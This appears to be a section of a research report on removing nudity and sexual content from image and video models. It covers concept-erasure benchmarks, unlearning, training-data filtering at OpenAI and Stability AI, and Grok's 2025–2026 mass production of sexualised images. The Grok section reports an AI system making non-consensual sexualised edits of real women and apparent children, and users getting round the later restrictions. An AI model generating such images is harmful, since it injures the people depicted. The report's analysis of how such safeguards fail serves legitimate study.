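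Wei and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove both nudity and violence. On I2P, NudeNet's detections fell from 560 to 116. By that total, the method looks like one of the more thorough ones, though RECE, a rival closed-form method that extends UCE, reached 98. However, 233 of the original 560 detections were bellies, armpits and feet. For female breasts, the category that most people would call nudity, the new method left 56 detections, while the five methods it was compared with left between 20 and 39.

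*SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same detector in nearly the opposite way, treating bellies, armpits, feet and even buttocks as ordinary content that a good method should preserve. A picture of a woman in a bikini could therefore count as a failure in one study and a success in the other, and neither score measures whether the picture sexualises her.

Researchers measure the quality of unrelated pictures separately, usually with FID, which compares the overall statistics of a model's pictures with those of a reference set. A lower score means a closer match. On everyday scenes, Wei and colleagues' edit raised FID only from 32.6 to 34.9, while RECE raised it to 40.4. Researchers also use a program called CLIP to score how well each picture matches its description. Both scores are averages over ordinary scenes, and the filtering experiments showed that an average can hide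 the loss of a single subject, such as playgrounds.

### Removing nudity by removing the person

A detector of exposed body parts finds none in a picture of static, so a method can get a perfect score for removing nudity by ruining every picture that might have contained it.

Kil and colleagues tested for this by adding a fourth label, "not relevant", for pictures that have collapsed, for instance because no recognisable person remains. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, labelled each result as safe, partly nude, fully nude or not relevant. Its labels for sexual content matched human judgements on 93% of 43 pictures. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a test set designed to defeat erasure.

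| Method | Fully nude | Not relevant | Safe or partly nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 3.8% | 45.6% |
| ESD (further training) | 13.9% | 7.6% | 78.5% |
| UCE (weight edit) | 49.4% | 3.8% | 46.8% |
| RECE (weight edit) | 0.0% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| SAFREE (steering) | 11.4% | 5.1% | 83.5% |
| Kil and colleagues (steering) | 2.5% | 1.3% | 96.2% |

RECE removed all full nudity, so a binary nudity test would rank it first, but 36 of its 79 pictures no longer showed anything relevant. On another set of 142 prompts, only 8.5% of its pictures were irrelevant, so the damage depends heavily on the prompt. The last column includes partly nude pictures, so it is not the share of harmless ones.

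Yang and colleagues found a similar case in Infinity-8B, which is not a diffusion model. It starts with a one-cell grid for the whole picture and then works through finer grids. They measured how much attention the model paid to the word "nude" at each stage. Nearly all of it occurred at the first stage, and in the late stages it was about a ten-thousandth as large. They therefore trained the concept away at the first stage only. When they applied erasure methods designed for diffusion models to every stage, the pictures became incoherent, so they restricted those methods to the first stage too. They then asked 200 people to judge whether 100 pictures from each method contained nudity.

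| Method | People saw nudity | FID on ordinary scenes | Sensitive parts found on I2P | Other body parts found on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 25.3 | 282 | 529 |
| ESD-x | 7.2% | 52.2 | 77 | 176 |
| UCE | 51.7% | 22.8 | 233 | 463 |
| SACE | 17.5% | 23.5 | 71 | 375 |

ESD-x had the lowest rate of visible nudity, but its FID doubled, and Yang and colleagues describe its results as blurred and corrupted. The drop in other exposed body parts is harder to interpret, since a model that generates clothed people will also show fewer bellies. SACE better balanced removing nudity with preserving image quality, though people still saw nudity in more than one picture in six. Its FID is slightly uncertain because the paper's text gives 26.0 and its table gives 23.5, but both values are close to that of the unedited model.

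In this test, 81.7% of the pictures still contained nudity after the use of ESD-u, the variant meant to remove it. A developer cannot assume that a method that works on one kind of image model will work on another.

### Erasing nudity from a video model

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a method called CLEAR on Wan2.2-5B, an open-weight model that generates short videos from text descriptions. CLEAR is based on the idea that a concept may be harder to separate from others in one layer of the text encoder than in the next, so it searches for the layer where the concept is easiest to separate.

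At that layer, CLEAR uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the layer's numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It compares pairs of descriptions that are identical except for the concept to find which features are specific to the concept and which also serve other purposes. It then subtracts the concept-specific features, multiplied by a strength setting, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

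The researchers measured the share of video frames in which NudeNet still found nudity. They also scored how well each video matched its description.

| Method | Frames with nudity | Agreement with the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 0.231 |
| List of words to avoid | 55.5% | 0.237 |
| SAFREE | 48.7% | 0.217 |
| T2VUnlearning (further training) | 18.6% | 0.217 |
| CLEAR, strength 10 | 11.1% | 0.175 |
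| CLEAR, strength 12 | 3.2% | 0.093 |

The two methods that act on the prompt left about half of the frames nude, so they hardly count as erasure on this model. CLEAR removed the most nudity, but its videos also lost the most agreement with the description, about 24% at the standard strength compared with 6% for T2VUnlearning. Some loss is appropriate, because a video without the requested nudity no longer matches the request. But T2VUnlearning also removed most of the nudity, so this mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole difference. At strength 12 the agreement fell by almost half again.

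Xie and colleagues also compared CLEAR with subtracting a single direction, much like the projection in the earlier geometric example. The single direction left nudity in 24.5% of frames, which they take as evidence that sparse features separate concepts more cleanly. However, it kept an agreement of 0.199 with the description. When they turned CLEAR down to strength 8, agreement was similar, at 0.194, but 28.4% of frames contained nudity. The simpler method therefore removed slightly more nudity at about the same level of agreement, although its videos scored lower for looks.

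The headline figure needs independent confirmation. The paper reports 10.9% in one comparison and 32.9% in another for the layer that CLEAR selected. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, CLEAR reduced nudity from 69.6% of frames to 25.6%.

### Which neighbouring concepts suffer

Given the geometry of related concepts, erasure should do most of its damage close to the target. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in an experiment on ten concepts, where erasure damaged closely related concepts much more than randomly chosen ones.

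They also showed that the damage to other concepts depends on which concept replaces the target. They tested five kinds of replacement with the same erasure method and settings. Replacements that overlapped with the target did little harm to other concepts but left much of the target in place. Unrelated replacements suppressed the target strongly but did the most damage. The best balance came from a concept in the same category that lacks the target's defining features, such as a different breed of dog. UCE and similar methods usually leave this choice to the developer, so two teams could erase the same concept with the same method and damage different concepts.

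Erasing one concept can damage another more than it affects the target. Novello and Tonello erased the style of Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models. An automatic test recognised his style in every picture before the erasure and in 72% afterwards. Recognition of Picasso's style, which they had not tried to erase, fell from 100% to 58%, while recognition of Hokusai's stayed at 100%. When they erased Van Gogh and Monet together, recognition of Picasso's style fell only to 92%. A developer would have struggled to predict these results without running the test.

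Two benchmarks test for such effects systematically. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) selects concepts that look alike, share an artistic style, form a familiar pair, or are related as category and subcategory. It describes ripple effects, in which erasing one concept distorts pictures of related ones. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises earlier tests for checking only the erased concept. If a developer erases "car", for example, the test should also ask for a "red car".

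Tests on the second benchmark also showed that erasing related phrases step by step worked better than erasing them all at once. When researchers erased a whole family of phrases for couches or teddy bears at once, the models still drew couch-like and bear-like things. These tests cover only objects, and only properties that software can check, such as colour, size and material. They also leave out methods that retrain the model. A developer who wants to erase nudity would need the same kind of test for swimwear, breastfeeding and medical drawings.

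Some concepts, such as a particular person, seem easier to isolate. Zhang and colleagues traced 100 celebrities, 100 artistic styles and 100 objects through the cross-attention layers, and found that the effect of erasing a celebrity was concentrated in fewer places than that of erasing a style or an object. Xie and colleagues had more success removing faces than nudity. For five public figures, the average similarity between the generated face in the video and the real one fell from 0.50 to 0.02. Removing a named person from a model may therefore be more practical than removing a kind of picture, but it does not protect someone whose photograph the user uploads.

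### Deleted or only avoided

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure that can produce the same low score on an ordinary test. Some methods redirect the model's guidance so that it avoids the concept but can still draw it. Others destroy part of its ability to draw the concept. In the terms used so far, the first kind lowers willingness and the second lowers capability.

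Li and colleagues report that users can often recover an erased concept. They also describe a trade-off in which changing the weights enough to remove everything related to the concept tends to harm other pictures, while methods that protect other pictures tend to leave remnants of the concept.

This gives a developer a reason to prefer some destruction, despite the ruined pictures reported in the earlier tables. An open-weight model that only avoids nudity is safe only as long as nobody undoes the avoidance. Avoidance is easier to accept when the provider keeps the weights closed.

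### Making a language model unlearn

Developers of language models face the same problem with dangerous knowledge, and call its removal unlearning. The simplest method reverses ordinary training. Normally a model trains to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next word. For unlearning, the developer collects texts to forget and texts to retain, and trains the model to minimise

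λ × (loss on texts to retain) − (loss on texts to forget)

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the unwanted texts badly, and this reward has no upper limit. Cutting the probability of a correct word from 100% to 1% adds as much reward as cutting it from 1% to 0.01%, although the second cut achieves almost nothing useful. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers, and those weights also serve grammar and other subjects. A higher λ protects those abilities but weakens the unlearning, just as λ₁ does in UCE.

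In an image-making assistant, unlearning sexual matters could also weaken refusals, because the conversational model still has to recognise a sexual request.

### Giving a skill its own place during training

All these methods try to separate skills that training has already mixed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests selective gradient masking, which keeps them apart from the start. A gradient lists how training on an example would adjust each of the model's weights. Before training, the developer reserves some weights for knowledge that may need to be removed later. When the model trains on text labelled as containing that knowledge, the method blocks adjustments to all the other weights, so only the reserved ones change. After training, the developer can remove the knowledge by disabling the reserved weights.

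The researchers trained a language model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared masking with two ways of filtering the training articles. The weak filter left out only articles classified as biology. The strict filter also left out medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a good deal of biology. Masking reduced the model's ability in biology more than either filter did for the same loss of ability in other subjects.

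Masking is most useful compared with filtering when the labels are wrong. If a filter misses an article, the whole model learns from it. With masking, unlabelled biology articles still changed mostly the reserved weights, which the researchers inferred from the size of the adjustments in each part of the model. This is probably because the reserved weights already handle biology, so a new biology article changes them first. The separation would then reinforce itself during training.

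This is the best evidence that skills can be separated more cleanly than the erasure experiments suggest. If it worked for pictures, it would help with the problem Creţu and colleagues found: even a good filter left many thousands of pictures of children in the data. A developer would label the explicit pictures it could find, and the reserved weights would absorb most of what the classifier missed.

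The developer has to decide what to remove before training starts, and cannot apply the method to an existing model. Masking improves the trade-off, but some loss elsewhere remains. The method may also be harder to apply to pictures than to encyclopaedia articles, because the model might rebuild much of the removed skill from the faces, skin and poses that it still has to draw.

### Whether separation holds in larger models

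Wikipedia is much smaller and tidier than the billions of captioned pictures used to train a commercial image model. The biology experiment therefore cannot show how well masking would work at that scale, and the evidence on erasure in larger models is mixed.

Novello and Tonello argue that closed-form edits become less effective as models grow. These methods edit the cross-attention weights, which number 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL, and the researchers think that a concept spreads out among those weights. Their results for nudity only partly support the claim that edits weaken with size. RECE reduced nudity by 74% in the smaller model and 62% in the larger, but UCE reduced it by about 40% in both. They propose forcing most of the edited weights to zero, which concentrates the change in a few of them. On I2P prompts, SDXL produced 61 images in which NudeNet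 found exposed body parts. UCE reduced this to 37 and the new method to 16.

Steering was also less effective on a newer model. Kil and colleagues applied their method to seven kinds of harmful content, including sexual content and violence. It raised the share of safe or partly safe pictures from 35% to 74% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 41% to 65% in Stable Diffusion 3.

Larger models may tolerate retraining better than smaller ones. When Xie and colleagues used T2VUnlearning to erase nudity, the image quality score fell by 19% in CogVideoX-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, and by less than 3% in Wan2.2, which has 5 billion. The two models differ in more than size, so this is only weak evidence. Settling the question would require training several sizes of the same image model, erasing nudity from each, and testing them all on nudity, swimwear and medical pictures.

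## What developers found when they filtered sexual images from released models

Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI and Stability AI, the company behind the later versions of Stable Diffusion, released several large models after filtering sexual pictures out of their training data. Their accounts are weaker evidence than experiments, because a company usually changes several things between versions. But they cover models that millions of people used and include complaints about damage that a standard quality test might miss.

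### DALL·E 2 and the missing women

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, which it released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures after removing sexual and violent ones. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built the filter. OpenAI started with a few hundred examples of pictures to remove and to keep. People then checked pictures the filter had flagged, which reduced false alarms. To find what the filter missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, identified the kinds of picture they tended to get wrong, and searched the collection for similar ones.

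OpenAI set the filter to catch as much as possible and accepted many false alarms. It reasoned that teaching the model more later would be much easier than making it forget something. The filter removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those pictures broke none of the company's rules.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier model GLIDE with identical settings, one on the full collection and one on the filtered collection. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material when asked for it, though OpenAI gave no rates. It also drew fewer women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

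OpenAI found a likely cause in the captions, where filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would now appear about 91 times for every 100 uses of "man". OpenAI suggested that web pictures show women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that the classifier might be biased.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do this for every subject at once, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one. A picture judged 80% likely to come from the full collection received a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a powerful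 one might have learned to copy the filter's decisions instead of recognising broad kinds of picture that had become rarer. With the new weights, the frequencies of both words came within about 1% of their original values.

Reweighting makes the remaining pictures of women count for more in training, but it cannot bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely. If the filter had taken out nearly every picture of a woman in a swimsuit, reweighting could still restore the overall influence of pictures of women, but almost all the women in them would be wearing something else.

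The filter discarded harmless pictures before the model could learn from them, so a more accurate filter would have avoided much of this damage. The damage therefore does not show that skills are entangled inside the model.

### A looser filter for DALL·E 3

For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for particular kinds, such as graphic sexualisation. The company did this, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), because it left more pictures to train on and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, who were overrepresented in the pictures that the broad filters removed.

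An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content. It also sometimes sexualised people, especially women, in response to harmless descriptions, such as someone enjoying a picnic in a park. OpenAI does not compare this version with one trained under the stricter filter, so it is unclear how much the looser filter contributed. The company added safeguards, including one that steers image generation away from sexual content. The released system produced sexualised images 0.7% of the time when tested on harmless descriptions chosen to provoke them.

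### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI could not rely on safeguards of this kind, because anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it without them. In November 2022 it released version 2.0, which it had trained on data filtered to remove adult content. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users in a chat, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." A model that had learned both might combine them. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he said that one or the other had to be removed.

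The training pictures themselves were also a more direct reason to filter. They came from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5 billion web pictures. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* recounts that the collection later turned out to contain more than a thousand verified instances of CSAM.

LAION, the group that compiled the collection, also supplied a detector that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists Stability's threshold for version 2.0 as 0.1. The filter could therefore discard a picture that the detector rated almost 90% likely to be safe.

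Within weeks, Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company also reported that version 2.0 had become much better at architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. For version 2.1, it raised the filter's threshold to 0.98, which removes only pictures that the detector rates as almost certainly adult content. It then trained the standard-resolution model for 220,000 steps beyond the original 1.4 million. The company claimed that anatomy and hands had improved and that the filter still removed adult content.

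Versions 2.0 and 2.1 come closer to an experiment than any other released products, because 2.1 started from the weights of 2.0 and kept the same text encoder. The comparison suggests that the strict filter had harmed pictures of people and that a fairly short period of training could repair some of the harm. However, the extra training might have improved anatomy even with the strict filter. Stability would have had to train another copy of 2.0 for just as long with that filter to find out, and neither the announcement nor the model card reports such a test.

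Some users blamed the wrong change when version 2.0 no longer imitated certain popular artists. They accused Stability of removing those artists' work from the data, which Mostaque denied. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* had announced a new text encoder along with the filter, and Mostaque said the old encoder had learned about many more artists and celebrities than the new one. Fortune (2022) also reported that only the change in sexual content came from cleaning up the data.

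### What the filtered versions could still draw

The strict filter did not stop Stable Diffusion from producing sexual pictures. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) compared version 1.4 with the filtered version 2.0 on the sexual prompts in I2P, a benchmark that erasure researchers also use. Software judged 35% of version 1.4's pictures inappropriate, and 29% of version 2.0's. Steering version 1.4 away from such content during image generation reduced its rate to 6%.

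The fall from 35% to 29% may understate the filter's effect, because one of the two classifiers behind these figures often raises false alarms. If, for illustration, 20 percentage points of each figure were false alarms, the true rates would be 15% and 9%, and the filter would have cut the rate by 40% rather than 17%.

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared later versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5, trained on unfiltered data, consistently produced many unsafe pictures. Version 2.1 was better at avoiding explicit pictures when the prompt contained openly sexual words, but it still linked words about art with sexual content. One possible reason is that a detector set to remove only near-certain cases lets many painted nudes through. The text encoder also changed between 1.5 and 2.1, so filtering may not explain all of the difference between them. SDXL, the next major version,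 produced markedly less sexual content than either.

Mostaque also told critics of the filter that users could add sexual content back through fine-tuning. A group called Unstable Diffusion was already planning to raise money for unrestricted models. The Decoder reports that Mostaque, like OpenAI, thought adding material to a model was much easier than removing it. This is a good reason to filter a closed-weight model strictly and add material later, but it weakens the case for filtering an open-weight model, because anyone can restore sexual content to a model that can already draw children. Fine-tuning experiments by Creţu and colleagues showed that restoring a filtered concept takes little work.

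### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and the malformed bodies

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 12 June 2024. In *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company promised realistic hands and faces. Users quickly found that the model often drew people, especially people lying down, with twisted bodies and misplaced limbs. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* shows examples from ordinary requests, such as a person napping in a living room. One user reported getting a single decent picture in 20 attempts.

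The failures were uneven. In *Girl lying on the grass*, a discussion started by DIOcheng, users found that the new model could not draw that scene, though the older SDXL could. Some said the new model drew people well when they stood facing the camera, but not from the side or in other poses. Several praised its lettering and landscapes. But another user posted images of living rooms with badly drawn furniture, which a shortage of nude images in the training data would not easily explain.

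Many users blamed the filter. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind the Stable Diffusion 3 models, confirms that Stability removed explicit pictures before the main training. Justin Maier, who runs Civitai, a site for sharing image models, also blamed the company's safety measures. He had said the same about SDXL, arguing that a model that has not properly learned to draw penises will get fingers wrong too. 404 Media's reporter wrote that he did not know whether filtering was the cause, and Stability did not answer his request for comment.

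Users' complaints combine two explanations. One is that a filter might remove harmless pictures of people lying on beaches and beds, leaving the model with too few examples of the pose. This would be the same kind of mistake that made DALL·E 2 produce fewer pictures of women. The other is Maier's claim about fingers, which implies that a model learns something about the rest of the body from explicit pictures that it doesn't learn from pictures of clothed people. If he were right, even a filter that removed only explicit pictures would make a model worse at drawing bodies. He offered no measurements, and ordinary photographs contain plenty of fingers. He also has an interest in the answer, because Civitai defends its users' freedom to make pornography.

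In July, Stability AI's *License Update* briefly attributed the problems mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". It did not mention the filter for sexual content. The filter could have made these poses rare by removing too many harmless pictures, but the explanation fits equally well if the web had few captioned pictures of people lying down, or if something else in the data preparation had made them scarce.

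Nobody has isolated the cause, and there are several candidates.

| Possible cause | Reason to suspect it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sexual pictures | Stability's strict filter for version 2.0 removed many people | SDXL could draw the same scene, though Maier says Stability filtered its data too |
| Filter for unattractive pictures | It may have favoured posed, front-facing portraits | Untested on its own |
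| Removal of near-duplicates | It may have thinned out variations on a pose | OpenAI removed almost a quarter of its pictures this way, and people slightly preferred the resulting model |
| Small model | A larger version reportedly drew the same prompt far better | The report is anonymous, and the two versions may differ in other ways |
| Safety changes after training | Some users thought anything close to a sexual request ruined the picture | Nobody has shown that Stability made such changes |
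| Network design or training method | Stability changed both for the next version | It did not say that either had caused the fault |
| Short descriptions | Some users thought the model needed long ones | One user still saw errors after trying a longer one |

The report about the larger version comes from a reply in a forum thread started by j4k3. The commenter compared the downloadable model with the one behind Stability's paid service and concluded that the full model was good. If both models learned from the same filtered pictures, the filter alone cannot explain the malformed bodies. But a larger model might need fewer examples to learn a pose.

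The next release did not settle the question. In October 2024, Stability AI conceded in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that the earlier model had not fully met its standards. The new Medium model had 2.5 billion parameters, a revised design and a different training procedure, so even if it draws bodies well, any of these changes could be responsible.

### How filtering could harm bodies but not average quality

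In the controlled experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, removing every picture flagged as unsafe caused no measurable loss of quality. The complaints about Stable Diffusion are consistent with that finding, because a model can fail completely at a rare pose while its average quality score barely changes. Stability evaluated the version 2 models on 10,000 captions of everyday photographs. If one caption in 200 described a person lying down and the model ruined every such picture, 50 pictures would be malformed and the average score would fall by half a percent at most.

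The filters also differed in how much they removed. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of their pictures, while OpenAI removed about 5% for DALL·E 2. Stability gave no percentage for version 2.0, but described the drop in pictures of people as dramatic.

The total amount removed is still only a rough guide to the damage, which depends on which pictures go and whether enough similar ones remain. If people lying down appear in 0.5% of a collection and the filter discards four fifths of those pictures, the model loses most of its examples of the pose, but the collection shrinks by only 0.4%. In principle, a filter that removes just 1% of a collection could therefore damage the model's ability to draw a rare pose. Conversely, OpenAI discarded almost a quarter of its collection as near-duplicates without making the model's pictures worse.

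Researchers could test this because Friedrich and colleagues have released their trained models and training code. They could ask the models trained with and without unsafe pictures to draw people sleeping, stretching or wrestling, and have human judges count the malformed bodies. More errors from the filtered model would support the users' explanation. If there was no difference, removing about 1% of the training pictures would look safe even for unusual poses, though a filter as strict as version 2.0's might still do harm.

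### What developers disclose about recent models

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in 2026, OpenAI says only that classifiers help limit explicit material in the training data. It does not say how strict the classifiers are, how many pictures they remove, or how the removal affects pictures of women. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI had published the share of pictures removed and the change in captions about women.

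According to its 2025 report on the first Qwen-Image, the Qwen Team filtered out sexual pictures early in data selection and added realistic portraits later. The portraits may make up for harmless pictures of people that the filter discarded, much as Stability's looser threshold brought people back into its data. They also make the filter's effect harder to judge from outside, because if the finished model draws people well, the filter may have done no harm or the portraits may have repaired the damage.

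To judge a filter, outsiders would need to know its threshold, what share of the pictures of each subject it removed, and roughly how many sexual pictures it missed. They would also need to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one, on both sexual requests and ordinary pictures of bodies. Independent tests can provide some of this information. Friedrich and colleagues measured how often released models produce unsafe pictures, and gave each developer the results before publication so that it could respond. But such a test measures only the finished model, so it cannot separate the effect of the data filter from that of later changes to the weights.

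## The Grok case of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Stability AI tried to keep sexual pictures out of their models' training data, but Elon Musk's company xAI, which developed Grok, offered some sexual material as a feature. People can use Grok on Musk's social network X or through a separate app and website. X and xAI now belong to his rocket company SpaceX (Insurance Journal, 2026), and xAI has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

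### From the "spicy" setting to photo editing

In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" setting to Grok's image and video generator. Within days, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that it had made nude deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited her test in a complaint asking authorities to investigate. Musk has said Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The Swift deepfakes broke even that rule, because she is a real person. In September Business Insider (2025) reported that some xAI workers had come across sexual content, including AI-generated CSAM.

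The photo-editing feature arrived on X on 29 December, according to Holyrood. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The feature had launched only two days before Musk's post, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase each caused.

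Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that engagement on X had reached a record high but did not mention the images.

### Two rounds of restrictions

X first limited image-making through its Grok account to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while Holyrood gives 9 January. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still make the same edits.

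On 14 January X said that technical measures now stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. Storey's *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* also quotes a promise to block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where doing so is illegal. Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

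Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January the Grok account was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still putting women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule seems to have restricted particular garments more than sexualised images in general.

### How researchers counted the pictures

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualised. All three used AI models to label the pictures, because nobody could check millions by hand.

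| Who counted | Pictures examined | Dates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, produced the most widely quoted estimate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center labelled 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. The Center applied these shares to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted, which gave about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of likely children.

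Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to decide whether each was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Applying their rate of 41% to 4.4 million images gives an estimate of 1.8 million sexual images of women. This is lower than the Center's figure but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because it leaves out men and children, and they describe it as conservative.

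The AI Forensics figures support this reading. For the organisation's report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini model to label whether each picture showed a person, how old they looked and what they were wearing. Of the pictures with minimal clothing, 81% showed women. Women in minimal clothing therefore appeared in about 43% of the whole sample, close to the 41% in The New York Times. The two samples overlap by only one day and use different labels, so the match may be partly luck.

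Other early estimates vary much more. TechSpot reports a calculation by the researcher Genevieve Oh that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. The detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. The Center's total works out at 190 a minute, but Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual in the stream it observed, and did so before the number of images peaked.

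### How far the numbers can be trusted

Sampling error hardly affects the 3 million figure. With a sample of 20,000 pictures, the 65% estimate has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on 101 pictures, each of which represents about 231 on X. Sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

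Labelling errors also matter more for rare categories. If the Center's tool had missed 5% of the sexualised pictures and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be about 67% instead of 65%. But even one false alarm in every 1,000 pictures would account for 20 of the 101 pictures flagged as showing children, unless a person checked the flagged pictures and removed the mistakes. Missed pictures would make the count too low.

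AI Forensics counted fewer images of children after checking by hand. Gemini flagged about 400 pictures, 2% of the sample, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal clothing. The Center found 101 in a sample of the same size. Bouchaud counted only female subjects in minimal clothing, and most of his sample came from before the surge, so the difference does not show that either count was wrong. At his rate, the total for the Center's period would have been about 7,000.

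Bouchaud also checked 100 pictures by hand, and the results confirmed his main percentages. A sample of that size can reveal a large fault in the labelling, but its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and age is harder to confirm by eye.

The biggest disagreement is over what counts as sexualised. The Center included photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, and of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach picture counts. The Center also did not look at what users had asked for, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its total therefore does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented people, or pictures made without consent from any that people requested of themselves.

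Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Among replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post, and at least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the generated pictures, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. A large share of the edits therefore probably lacked consent, but the exact share can't be calculated from these figures, because the author of a post may not be the person in the photograph and the 97.5% includes people who only wanted Grok to answer a question.

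The counts show that Grok made a very large number of sexualised pictures, probably millions, but they do not prove that 3 million real people had their pictures altered against their will, or that all 23,338 pictures of apparent children would meet a legal definition of CSAM.

### Why removing pornography would have missed most of it

Most of the sexualised pictures seem to have shown people in swimwear or underwear, not fully nude. Bouchaud's 53% refers to clothing of this kind, and many of the Center's examples showed bikinis, some transparent. None of the three counts includes a separate figure for nudity.

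Removing Grok's ability to make explicit pictures would probably not have prevented most of the sexualised images that appeared on X. Even if xAI had removed every explicit picture from Grok's training data and the removal had worked perfectly, Grok could still have edited a photo of a stranger to put them in a bikini. The change would have prevented explicit pictures, which may have been among the most harmful.

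A stricter developer could try to remove the model's ability to depict people in swimwear as well, but users could move on to another garment, as they did with leotards in January. Each further removal would also take away another ordinary use of the model, and none could take consent into account.

The "spicy" setting, by contrast, did produce nudity. A proposed class action filed in California in January 2026 alleges that the setting almost always showed women naked from the waist up, even when the user had not asked for nudity (summarised in Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes*). Removing explicit material from the training data might have reduced this output considerably, but xAI intended Grok to produce some nudity, so it had a reason to keep the skill.

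### Whether the January restrictions held

In February 2026, nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of controlled prompts through Grok to test the new limits. Grok still produced non-consensual sexualised images, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) concludes that the restrictions stopped some of the more obvious requests but users could still get around them.

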